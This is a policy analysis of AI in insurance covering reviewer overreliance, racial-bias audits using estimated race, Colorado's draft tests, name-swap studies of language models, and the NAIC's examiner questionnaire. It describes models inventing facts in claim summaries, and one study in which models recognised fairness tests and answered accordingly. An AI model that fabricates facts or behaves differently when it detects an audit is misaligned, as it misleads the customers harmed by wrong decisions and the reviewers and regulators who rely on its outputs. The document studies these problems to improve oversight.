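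*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians who use AI. The researchers asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its output. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without highlighting and by 9.1 with it, and the gap between those two figures is small enough to be due to chance. Many clinicians followed the biased model even though the highlighting showed that it relied on irrelevant areas.

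A claims adjuster might do better than these clinicians. Judging an X-ray takes skill, and there may be no quick way to confirm a diagnosis, whereas anyone can search a claim file for an inspection report. But an adjuster also reads many more correct summaries. If one summary in 200 contains an invented fact and she reads 40 a day, she will see about one a week, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

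### Making review work

Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, where following a highlighted path was much easier than finding one, people accepted wrong answers less often when given explanations. In a claim summary, a link from each sentence to its source page could serve the same purpose. If the link for "inspection found worn shingles" leads to an advertisement, an adjuster can reject the sentence in a few seconds.

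Links from a summary to its source do not show what the summary omits, so someone still has to read the original in at least some cases. At one minute a page, a 90-page medical report takes an hour and a half. An underwriter with ten minutes can check the few facts that determine the price, but she cannot know what the summary left out.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. People also tended to like the most effective designs least. Asking adjusters to form their own view of every claim would lose much of the time the AI saves, but an insurer could reserve this step for denials and large payments, in line with Imsirovic's advice to regulators.

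Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the model. The suit against UnitedHealth alleges that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If that is true, an employee who noticed a mistake had an incentive not to correct it. An insurer can avoid creating this pressure by recording why reviewers overrule a model, without treating each disagreement as poor performance.

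An insurer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in a sample of summaries and correcting them before any decision. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. This test is more informative than counting how often reviewers overrule the model, because a low count could mean either that the model is accurate or that nobody is checking.

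Even imperfect review can be worthwhile. If a model invents a fact in 1% of 100,000 files and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, the number of affected files falls from 1,000 to 300. People also contribute judgement that models still lack. The claims experts in *InsClaimBench* made the right payment decision more often than the best model. Reviewers can also phone a customer to ask, for example, who inspected a roof.

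## Discrimination audits

A reviewer who reads one claim file at a time cannot tell whether a model refers Black homeowners to fraud investigators more often than white homeowners, because each referral may look reasonable on its own. A discrimination audit can reveal such a pattern by comparing the two groups' referral rates. Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* reports that nearly a third of the health insurers in the NAIC's survey did not regularly test their models for bias.

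### Estimating race from a name and an address

American insurers rarely know their customers' race, so an auditor usually has to estimate it. The most common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

*P*(*r* | *s*, *g*) = *P*(*r* | *s*) *P*(*g* | *r*) / Σ *P*(*r′* | *s*) *P*(*g* | *r′*)

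*P*(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to racial group *r*, and this share usually comes from census tables. *P*(*g* | *r*) is the share of group *r* that lives in area *g*. The sum runs over all groups.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, ignoring other groups. Of every 10,000 Black Americans, 4 live in her area, compared with 1 of every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that she is Black is then 0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73%. A newer version, BIFSG, also uses her first name. If that name is half as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, the estimate falls to 57%.

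The formula assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. This is often false, because relatives with the same surname tend to live near each other.

Researchers developed BISG to study disparities in healthcare, and American regulators later used it in cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether estimated race could support actions with serious legal and financial consequences. Researchers can check the estimates against mortgage records, because mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race. Two studies that Xin and colleagues cite found that estimated race exaggerated the gaps in mortgage data, but other work found that it could also understate them.

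### Colorado's draft tests

The most detailed test that an insurance regulator has proposed is in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, released for comment in September 2023. The draft covered only life insurance underwriting, and only insurers that used outside data (ECDIS) or models built on it. It would have required these insurers to sort applicants into four groups (Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white) using BIFSG, and to compare approvals and prices across these groups every year.

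For approvals, the insurer fits a logistic regression, which models a yes-or-no outcome:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ Hispanic + *b*₂ Black + *b*₃ API + controls

Here *p* is the probability of approval. Each race variable is 1 for applicants in that group and 0 for everyone else, so each *b* measures the gap between that group and white applicants. To compare similar applicants, the insurer may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. Medical history is not on the list, so a real difference in health between groups would count towards the gap at this stage.

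For prices, the insurer fits a linear regression of the premium per $1,000 of cover on the same race variables and controls. In both cases, the insurer must investigate further only if a gap passes two thresholds.

| | Approvals | Premiums |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | Difference from white applicants has a p-value below 0.05 | Difference from white customers has a p-value below 0.05 |
| Second threshold | Gap of at least 5 percentage points | At least 5% above the average for all policies |
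| If a gap passes both | Test each variable | Test each variable |

A p-value below 0.05 means that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. The second threshold means that an insurer with millions of customers doesn't have to investigate trivial gaps, but it can also leave large ones uninvestigated. If the insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 85.1% of Black applicants, the gap is 4.9 points and the insurer can stop, even though its refusal rate is about 50% higher for Black applicants (14.9%) than for white applicants (10%).

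The premium threshold has a similar weakness because the average includes the group being tested. If a group holds 40% of an insurer's policies and pays 8% more than everyone else, the overall average is 3.2% above what the others pay. The group's premium is then only about 4.7% above that average, so the insurer would not have to investigate.

If a gap passes both thresholds, the insurer fits two more regressions. The first includes every variable from outside data and traditional underwriting, and the second adds estimated race. If the coefficient of any outside variable differs between the two, the draft treats that variable as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must take immediate steps to correct the problem.

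This last test could clear the variable that caused the gap. Suppose an insurer's price rises in a straight line with a credit-based risk score and depends on nothing else, and Black customers have higher scores on average. Two customers with the same score pay the same price, so adding race to a model of prices explains nothing further and leaves the score's coefficient unchanged. The score therefore passes the test even though it causes the whole gap. The comparison would be more informative if the insurer modelled claims instead of its own prices, because a score might predict claims partly by acting as a proxy for race.

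Harmless variables could also fail the test. The draft sets no minimum for the difference between the coefficients, and in real data almost any coefficient changes slightly when a new variable enters the regression.

### A testing duty without a test

Colorado has not adopted these tests. Its statute requires the insurance commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance on how an insurer can demonstrate "to the extent practicable" that it has tested its outside data and models. The American Council of Life Insurers proposed its own version of the life insurance rule in June 2024. *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standards were still under consideration in September 2025.

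The governance regulation in force requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in an annual report. The Colorado Division of Insurance waived this requirement because there was no official test. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited the waiver to life insurers' reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, and required the description in later reports. The Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, private motor and health insurers and lasts until the Division adopts testing rules for each.

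The rest of the regulation still applies. An insurer whose testing detects racial discrimination has to correct it, as Alvarez and colleagues note. This gives an insurer a reason not to test thoroughly. It can choose its own method and thresholds, and it does not have to describe them in its report.

### New York, the EU and real differences in risk

New York's circular letter takes a more flexible approach. It asks insurers to check whether outside data or AI disproportionately affects a protected group, then whether a legitimate reason explains the effect, and finally whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The letter suggests several statistical measures but sets no threshold like Colorado's five points. Xin and colleagues note that both New York and Colorado contemplate using estimated race when an insurer lacks the real data.

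The second step in New York raises the main dispute about these audits, which is how to treat a gap that reflects real differences in risk. Insurers traditionally follow actuarial fairness, the principle that a premium should reflect a customer's expected cost, as *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains. On this view, a group with higher claims should pay more on average, and equal average premiums would be unfair to everyone else. Colorado's statute partly accepts this view, treating a disproportionate outcome as unfair only if it goes beyond what the insurance practice, including losses and costs, reasonably explains. However, the draft tests have no step that compares the gap with claims.

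Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi argue that insurers should test calibration within each group, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). Suppose an insurer predicts $500 of claims a year for certain drivers. If the white drivers among them claim $500 on average and the Black drivers claim $430, the insurer is overcharging the Black drivers. If both groups claim $500, the prices pass the test, even if more Black drivers fall into expensive categories for other reasons. This test fits the purpose of a premium better than requiring equal average premiums across groups. But it works slowly in life insurance, where the deaths that would reveal an overcharge may be decades away.

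In the EU, an insurer must charge a man and a woman with the same risk profile the same premium. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) describes guidelines under which insurers may still use a true risk factor that correlates with gender, but not a factor that merely substitutes for gender. For example, if powerful cars cause more expensive accidents, an insurer can charge more for them even if men are more likely to drive them.

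EU law also prohibits racial discrimination in access to services, including neutral-looking practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. But it does not specify a regression or threshold for insurers to use in testing for discrimination, and EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. A Colorado-style audit would therefore be harder to run in the EU.

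True risk factors are hard to separate from proxies for race or ethnicity in a language model, because a single word can be both. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) asked seven models to rate the safety of 186 neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles. Map coordinates barely affected the ratings, but neighbourhood names lowered them more in areas with more Black residents in Chicago and more Hispanic residents in Los Angeles. In Los Angeles, the effect remained after the researchers accounted for crime and income. The names also carried accurate information about crime, so hiding them would have removed both the bias and some of the accuracy.

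Similar associations could lead a model to write in an underwriting summary that a property is "in a high-crime area" when nothing in the file mentions crime. The model might do this more often for some groups' neighbourhoods than for others'.

### Changing the name on the file

Researchers can test a language model for bias without estimating anyone's race. They give it two files that are identical except for a name or another cue, and compare the answers. The method comes from hiring studies in which researchers sent employers identical CVs under different names.

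The strongest recent test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found that names chosen to signal race and gender had almost no effect on models' judgments. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judged job applications, credit files and emergency patients across 40,726 requests. Each model rated every case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it and ranked it in a group of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points.

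A null result is convincing only if the test could have found a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial disparities in the rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.5 positions as 0.48 but could not reliably detect a gap of 0.1. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones.

The models also recognised obvious tests. When four applications differed only in a name, the models always ranked them as tied. When asked the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties reveal little about race. When the applications varied in quality, the models gave that explanation only 2% of the time. An insurer that audits its claims model should therefore mix test files with ordinary ones.

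The same study nearly produced a false alarm because the two groups had accidentally received applications of different quality. With reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the difference fell to 0.01 once the researchers compared the same applications. An insurer could easily make this mistake with real claims, which are never identical.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 older models on short synthetic cases in ten fields, including insurance claims. Changing the claimant's apparent identity reversed 4.5% of the insurance decisions. Changing only the punctuation or a single synonym reversed about 5% of decisions across all the fields, so the names made no measurable difference. The insurance figure comes from only about 110 pairs of cases, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

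The 5% should also concern insurers. If a comma can change whether a claim is paid, the model is unreliable for all claimants, and an audit that compares groups will not show this problem.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested a design in which the model only extracts facts and a fixed rule makes the decision. This reduced reversals for seven of nine models, but for GPT-5.2 they rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted facts inconsistently. Insurers that use language models mainly for extraction cannot assume that a neutral formula will remove bias.

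### Dialects and other cues

Models may be less biased by names than by other cues, such as dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and more likely to express anger, and judged the writers less educated. Claim files contain the customer's own words in emails and call transcripts. A summary that describes a calm caller as "agitated" could influence an adjuster or a fraud investigator, and an audit that changed only the name would not detect the problem.

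Bias may also depend on whether an insurer has the model compare claims or judge each one alone. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models compared tweets in two dialects than when they judged each tweet alone. Stating the dialect made the bias worse. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such pattern with names, so a tool that ranks claims by suspicion might pass a bias test that varies names but fail one that varies dialect.

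Different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used more than 14.8 million prompts. The cues changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and the measured bias varied in size and direction. An insurer's finding of "no racial bias" from a test with one list of names therefore shows little about how the model responds to other cues.

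Most of these experiments compare decisions or scores, but insurers also have to give reasons. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of open models on real mortgage applications, leaves open for future policy work whether examiners should require audits of the stated reasons as well as the outcomes, and whether a model's reason must be traceable to facts in the application. Both requirements would be useful in insurance, because a model might refuse two groups at the same rate but invent reasons more often for one of them.

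### The State Farm lawsuit

The best-known American case about racial disparities in claims handling began with a 2021 YouGov survey of about 800 white and Black homeowners insured by State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States. Bailey reports that the survey found large differences between the two groups in how long claims took, how much paperwork customers had to submit and how often they had to deal with company representatives.

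Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022, and a second homeowner, Riian Wynn, joined her in 2023. They allege that the program State Farm used to predict fraud was biased against Black homeowners and subjected them to extra scrutiny. They want to represent other Black policyholders in several states who faced extra paperwork, repeated contacts or waits of more than a month. State Farm denies the allegations and told Courthouse News that it was committed to treating all customers fairly and promptly paying what it owed.

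In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the main one, under the Fair Housing Act, continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. The plaintiffs had cited statistical evidence and plausibly connected it to State Farm's algorithms. The judge also rejected the argument that the McCarran-Ferguson Act barred the suit, but she left open the possibility of a different conclusion as the case developed.

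In February 2024 a magistrate judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure" either. He told the parties to identify the tools before examining them or collecting data on the whole class. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to make it hand over more material. As of February 2026, the parties were still exchanging evidence, and the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

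The survey can show that customers had different experiences, but not why. The differences could come from a biased fraud model, adjusters' judgement, or the claims themselves. To distinguish these causes, the plaintiffs need State Farm's records of which claims each tool flagged and what the adjusters did next.

The suit relies on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed removing its disparate impact rule (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule*, 2026). Removing the rule would not by itself end such suits, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them.

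### Invented facts in an approval rate

A discrimination audit can detect fabrication only if invented facts affect one group more than another. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 applications from each of two groups, and would approve 90% of each if its model made no mistakes. The model then invents facts that turn some of those approvals into refusals.

| Approvals reversed by invented facts | Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | Gap | Applicants wrongly refused |
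|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% in both groups | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0 | 360 |
| 2% in A, 6% in B | 88.2% | 84.6% | 3.6 points | 720 |

In the second row, the insurer has wrongly refused 360 people, but the audit correctly finds no discrimination because the model treats both groups equally badly. In the third row, the errors are discriminatory, and with this many applicants the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Colorado's draft would still have let the insurer stop there, because the gap is below five points. The errors would have to reverse about 7.6% of group B's approvals for the gap to reach five points. At a small insurer with 300 applicants in each group, a gap of 3.6 points might not even reach the first threshold, because chance could easily produce it.

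Errors in estimated race can hide more of the gap. Xin and colleagues show that when an auditor sorts people into estimated groups, the result for each group is a mixture of the true results:

estimated rate for group *k* = Σ (share of estimated group *k* who truly belong to group *j*) × (true rate for group *j*)

If 80% of the people the auditor places in group B belong there, and 95% of those placed in group A do, the estimated approval rates are 85.3% for B and 88.0% for A. The estimated gap is therefore 2.7 points, although the true gap is 3.6. At this level of accuracy, a true gap of nearly 6.7 points would appear as five.

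Using estimated race could understate or exaggerate a gap in premiums. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by postcode. They found that errors in estimated race varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and were still related to prices after they added controls. An insurer could cite this uncertainty to dispute a bad audit result, but it also makes good results less reassuring.

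Colorado's draft adds to the uncertainty because it does not specify how to assign applicants to racial groups from estimated probabilities. An applicant with a 57% chance of being Black might count as Black under one cut-off and drop out of the analysis under another. Earlier research that Xin and colleagues cite found that this choice can strongly affect the measured gap.

A model can have different error rates across racial groups without reacting to race. In *InsClaimBench*, all six models made worse payment decisions on medical claims than on other types. Kimi-K2.6, for example, was right on 86.8% of motor claims but only 69.9% of medical claims. If 20% of one group's claims are medical and the rest are motor, the model gets 16.6% of that group's decisions wrong. If another group's claims are split evenly between the two types, it gets 21.6% wrong. Changing the names on the files would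 not reveal this disparity, because the model would make the same mistakes under any name.

The controls in an audit can also hide fabrication. Colorado's draft lets life insurers control for tobacco use. Suppose a model that reads medical reports invents "former smoker" in 6% of Black applicants' files and 2% of white applicants' files. The regression compares applicants with the same recorded tobacco use, so it would attribute any price increases from the invented entries to smoking. The later test of individual variables would not catch the problem either, because it compares coefficients only for outside data, and the draft classes medical and other information from the application as traditional, even in digital form.

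An insurer could find this problem by comparing error rates between groups instead of comparing prices. If it checked 500 files from each group against the original medical reports, it could expect to find 10 invented entries in one group and 30 in the other. With the same errors in estimated race as before, it would find about 11 and 26, a difference that is still unlikely to be due to chance. At half an hour per file, the check would take 500 hours, and the insurer would also learn how often its model invents a smoking history overall.

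## What examiners ask for and how rules are enforced

An insurer can measure how often its model invents a smoking history by checking its files against the original medical reports, but its regulator learns the result only if an examiner asks. The NAIC has been drafting a set of questions about AI, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which state examiners can send to insurers. The working group first called it the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" but changed the name because people misunderstood its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Examiners use the answers to decide what to look at next. The questions do not certify or rate insurers, and they add nothing to the law.

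Version 5.0, which the NAIC released at the end of August 2026, has four questionnaires, called exhibits. An examiner can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for work outside the examination.

### Counting models

Exhibit A is a table with a row for each part of the business, such as marketing, underwriting, claims and fraud. In each row, the insurer enters how many AI systems it uses and how many it introduced recently. It also counts the models that have a "direct consumer impact" and those that have a material financial impact. Version 5.0 divides both counts into generalised linear models, generative or agentic models, and everything else.

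This division lets an examiner see whether an insurer's nine models are pricing formulas or language models. But generative and agentic models share a column, so a tool that drafts letters counts the same as an agent that pays claims. The table also doesn't show how heavily the insurer uses each model, so one that summarises ten claims a year counts as much as one that summarises 200,000.

The definition of direct consumer impact might not cover the summary of the couple's roof claim. Under the Supplement, a system can automate a decision, augment it by suggesting an answer to a person, or support it by providing information without a suggestion. Only automation and augmentation count as direct consumer impact. A summary that mentions an inspection and worn shingles only provides information, so it counts as support. If the model added "consider a lower payment", it would be augmenting the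 decision, although the invented inspection could cost the couple just as much either way.

Suppose an insurer uses two AI systems for claims, one that proposes repair costs from photographs and one that summarises files. Its claims row could show two systems in use, one "other" model with direct consumer impact and no generative models. An examiner might still find the summarising tool, because the last column lists what the systems do and a second part of the exhibit includes an inventory of models. A cautious insurer might also count the tool, since the definition gives less emphasis to back-office systems only if they do not materially affect a particular consumer. The NAIC's model bulletin avoids this ambiguity because it covers AI that supports decisions as well as AI that makes them.

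### Policies and high-risk models

Exhibit B covers the AIS Program, the insurer's written governance and controls. It comes as either open-ended questions or a checklist. After feedback from the pilot, the NAIC added a column to the checklist where the insurer gives the document and page number for each policy. An examiner can then read the policy instead of relying on the insurer's description.

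The open-ended question most relevant to fabrication covers systems that directly affect consumers. The insurer must state whether a person is involved, whether the volume is high, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. These answers are more informative when read together. If 30 adjusters each handled 40 files in an eight-hour day and 20 adjusters now do the same work, the time per file has fallen from 12 minutes to 8. An insurer that relies on those adjusters to catch invented facts should be able to explain how they do it in less time.

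Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the working group that the most consistent answer he hears to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. He suggested that a company should be able to show an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. An examiner could easily add this request to Exhibit B. However, the NAIC does not intend the exhibit to create new requirements, so an insurer with no procedure for finding invented facts could say so without breaking a rule.

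Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models. Its 15 items include the model's name, version, vendor and limitations, whether the insurer can modify it, and when the insurer last tested it. The insurer sets the criteria for high risk, so it could rank its summarising tool as low-risk and leave it out. An examiner can request the insurer's risk assessment to check the ranking.

The NAIC wants that assessment to cover inherent risk, the risk before any controls. This stops an insurer from ranking a tool as low-risk just because an adjuster reads every summary. But the Supplement's definition of inherent risk comes from financial examinations, where it means the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting. That definition may miss wrongful denials, which save the insurer money, at least at first. Exhibit C separately includes models whose automated decisions could harm consumers,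 but a summary tool may not qualify because the adjuster still makes the decision.

In Item 11, the insurer describes how it validated the model before launch and how it monitors performance and tests outputs. The examples of what to test are "model drift, accuracy, unfair trade practices, unfair discrimination, performance degradation, etc." None of the four exhibits mentions fabrication, hallucination or whether a summary is faithful to its source.

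"Accuracy" could include all of these, but the insurer chooses what to measure. It might truthfully report that 99% of the statements in its summaries are correct, even if about 15% of the summaries contain an error. The examiner would have to ask what the 99% referred to and how many of the errors were inventions.

States can add their own questions, so an examiner doesn't have to wait for the NAIC to add one about fabrication. She could ask how many summaries, if any, the insurer's staff compared with the full file last quarter, and what happened to the claims whose summaries contained unsupported statements.

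Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, including aerial images, income, driving behaviour and voice analysis. For each type a model uses, the insurer explains how the model uses it and where the data came from. This works well for a pricing model, because an examiner can see at once whether the price depends on education or income. The list is less useful for a tool that summarises claims, because it has no row for letters, invoices or adjusters' notes, although the examiner can specify other types in the last row.

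### The pilot

Twelve states began testing the previous version in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Ten insurers were due to take part, according to Hilton (*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*).

The states used the questions in different ways. June minutes published by the NAIC (2026) mention market conduct examinations, financial examinations, financial analyses and general inquiries. Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chaired the working group, said in August that some states had added the questions to examinations already planned, while others had sent them as a one-off questionnaire. This difference matters for fabrication because an examiner already reading claim files can compare them with the insurer's answers, while a regulator who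 sends only a questionnaire has to rely on the insurer's own account.

The regulators met nearly every week to compare experiences, and Nicole Crockett of Florida said this collaboration made the pilot effective. The regulators also surveyed the participating companies. The changes in version 5.0 suggest that the pilot tested how the questions were worded more than whether companies answered them truthfully. The new version has clearer definitions, an explicit request for a model inventory and new questions about explainability and vendors' systems.

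### Industry objections

In December 2025, before the pilot began, regulators rejected a suggestion from the American Council of Life Insurers to narrow the scope by excluding algorithms that do not make decisions autonomously. They reasoned that such algorithms still influence decisions, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). By that reasoning, a claim summary belongs in the Supplement, so it is odd that version 5.0 might not count one as having a direct consumer impact.

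The council sent more detailed objections in July 2026, and the new version adopts some of its suggestions.

| The council's request | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Exclude generalised linear models | Includes them, in separate columns |
| Count only systems that deal with consumers or inform decisions that directly harm them | Counts systems that automate or augment decisions about consumers |
| Remove the row for legal and compliance work | Has no such row |
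| Let insurers give several states the same answers | Lets regulators accept earlier answers that are still current |
| Delete the list of data types | Keeps it |

The council's definition of consumer impact is narrower than the regulators', but its use of the word "informs" would be an advantage. A summary that leads an adjuster to deny a claim clearly informs a decision that harms the customer, even if the summary suggests nothing. The regulators could adopt that word without accepting the rest of the definition.

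The dispute over generalised linear models is harder to settle. The council argued that regulators already understand these formulas and should concentrate on systems whose outputs are hard to connect to their inputs. It cited an EIOPA analysis that found the formulas' risks come mainly from governance and business practices rather than the type of model. The NAIC replied in the Supplement that the formulas can still discriminate unfairly and need good data, validation and monitoring. Both points are reasonable, and separate columns are a sensible compromise because they let an examiner investigating prices concentrate on the formulas and one looking for invented facts skip them.

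The council also reported that "material financial impact" had confused companies. Version 5.0 ties the term to a dollar threshold, which either the regulator or the insurer sets. If an insurer sets the threshold at $5 million, a model that wrongly reduces 300 roof claims by $14,400 each falls below it, because the total is about $4.3 million. That threshold could be sensible for judging whether the insurer is solvent, but it has little to do with whether the insurer treats its customers fairly.

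### After version 5.0

The working group planned to collect comments on version 5.0 in September and release version 6.0 in October for another 14 days of comment. It would then consider version 7.0 for adoption at the autumn meeting, which NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) lists for 14–17 November in Dallas. It is unclear whether the NAIC adopted the Supplement there, and the later versions may have changed some of these questions. The working group may need a new chair, because Houdek left office on 4 December, according to Insurance Journal's *Wisconsin Insurance Commissioner Houdek Stepping Down* (2026).

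An early plan published by the NAIC (2026) made clear that states in the pilot could still take other action on AI, and at least two of the twelve have done so. Connecticut has proposed the ongoing testing that Rodriguez reported, and California is conducting its own survey of insurers. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the survey covers how insurers use AI, how they govern it and what role vendors play. Responses are due on 30 December, after a public workshop on 15 December. The state will use the results to decide whether consumers need more safeguards.

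States will keep insurers' answers to the Supplement confidential under state law, so the public may learn little from them. Confidentiality probably makes insurers more willing to admit problems. But it also means that if an examiner finds that a model reported inspections that never happened, the affected customers might not hear about it unless the state orders the insurer to contact them.

### Complaints and appeals

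Customers can also report errors to a regulator, but most invented facts would probably never get that far. Suppose a model invents facts that reduce the payments on 500 claims a year. If one in five letters mentions the invented fact, 100 customers could notice it. If a quarter of them object and the insurer corrects the error in 20 of those 25 cases, only five customers still have a reason to complain to the state, and their complaints might look like ordinary disagreements about roofs.

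The 20 corrected disputes are therefore valuable evidence only if the insurer records what went wrong. The checklist in Exhibit B covers whether the insurer identifies, tracks and addresses complaints that result from AI systems. Identifying these complaints is difficult because a customer who complains about a low payment usually doesn't know a model was involved. An employee has to trace the payment back to the summary, then search the file for the inspection. If she just approves the missing money and closes the complaint, the insurer learns nothing about its model.

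Appeal figures, such as the 90% in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, are easy to misread for a similar reason. Suppose a health insurer denies 100,000 requests, patients appeal 1,000 of the denials and the insurer reverses 500. The reversal rate is 50%, but this is little evidence about the 99,000 denials that nobody appealed. Even if the insurer decided every appeal correctly, anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5% of all the denials could have been wrong.

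The reasons for reversals would be more useful than the rate. If 40 of the 500 reversals overturned denials that cited a fact found nowhere in the patient's records, the insurer should look for the same error in denials that nobody appealed. It can do this only if it records why each denial was reversed.

In health insurance, patients who lose an appeal to their insurer can often request an independent external review. A reviewer who reads the original medical records might notice that a model's output included a failed treatment that never happened. But external review generally covers medical judgements, so patients may not qualify if their denial cites a policy exclusion that doesn't exist.

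### Market conduct examinations

In a market conduct examination, regulators can read claim files even when no one has complained about the claim. The Supplement adds questions to these examinations, but the NAIC's existing handbooks still govern how examiners choose companies and conduct the examinations.

A random sample of files is better at finding common errors than rare ones. Suppose an examiner reads 100 claim files and treats more than seven errors as a sign of a general problem. If a model adds made-up information to 2% of files and she catches every case in her sample, she can expect to find two. Her chance of finding more than seven is about one in 1,000. She would correct the two files and might reasonably conclude that the insurer's process was sound.

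An examiner would find more invented facts by choosing files where one is likely to have affected the payment. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims and reduced 800 payments because of existing damage, and 80 of those reductions rest on invented facts. A random sample of 100 from all the claims would include about one of the 80. A random sample of 100 from the reduced payments would include about ten, with roughly an 80% chance of including at least eight.

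Either method works only if the examiner compares the summary with the documents it was based on. If she treats the summary as evidence, a file looks complete even when the summary describes an inspection that never happened. She also needs the insurer to have kept the summary the adjuster saw, because running the model again might produce a different one.

### Fines and lawsuits

Even when a regulator proves a violation, the fine may be small. If a foundation model's fabrications affected 1,000 claims, the model claims act's $100,000 limit on fines for non-flagrant violations would amount to at most $100 per claim. Checking 3,000 summaries for half an hour each, at $50 an hour for staff time, would cost $75,000. An insurer that considered only the fine would have little financial reason to check, especially since it might never be caught. A commissioner's power to suspend the insurer's licence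 is a stronger deterrent, but it is much harder to use over unintentional errors.

Item 15 of Exhibit C covers any action against the insurer over its use of a particular model, as far as the law allows the insurer to disclose it. This includes fines and orders to repay customers, as well as informal agreements and voluntary compliance plans, which might never become public. An examiner in one state could therefore learn that another state had already found a problem with the same model.

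Private lawsuits can cost an insurer far more than a fine and can force it to hand over records. But suing is expensive for a couple who lost $14,400 on a roof, and they would first have to suspect that something in the file was invented. A class action spreads the cost among many customers, but the lawyers have to show that the insurer treated those customers in a similar way. Invented facts may differ from file to file, which makes this harder to show than in a case about one pricing formula. The best-known suits over insurers' algorithms, against UnitedHealth, Cigna and State Farm, are not mainly about generated text, so they offer little guidance on how a court would treat an invented fact.

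### New York's questions about agents

New York, which did not take part in the pilot, is gathering information about agentic AI. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that in early December the state's Department of Financial Services sent financial companies, AI developers and other technology firms a request for information about agents that deal with consumers. Its questions cover the agents' uses, benefits and risks; data and training; the agents' actions and the controls on them; and cybersecurity. Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow said the responses will inform future policy.

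The department has already identified financial institutions that use agents to automate insurance functions and serve customers. Agents are also becoming more able to act on their own. The British review that Imsirovic cited covered more than 177,000 agent tools. Over 16 months, the share of usage involving tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter to 65%.

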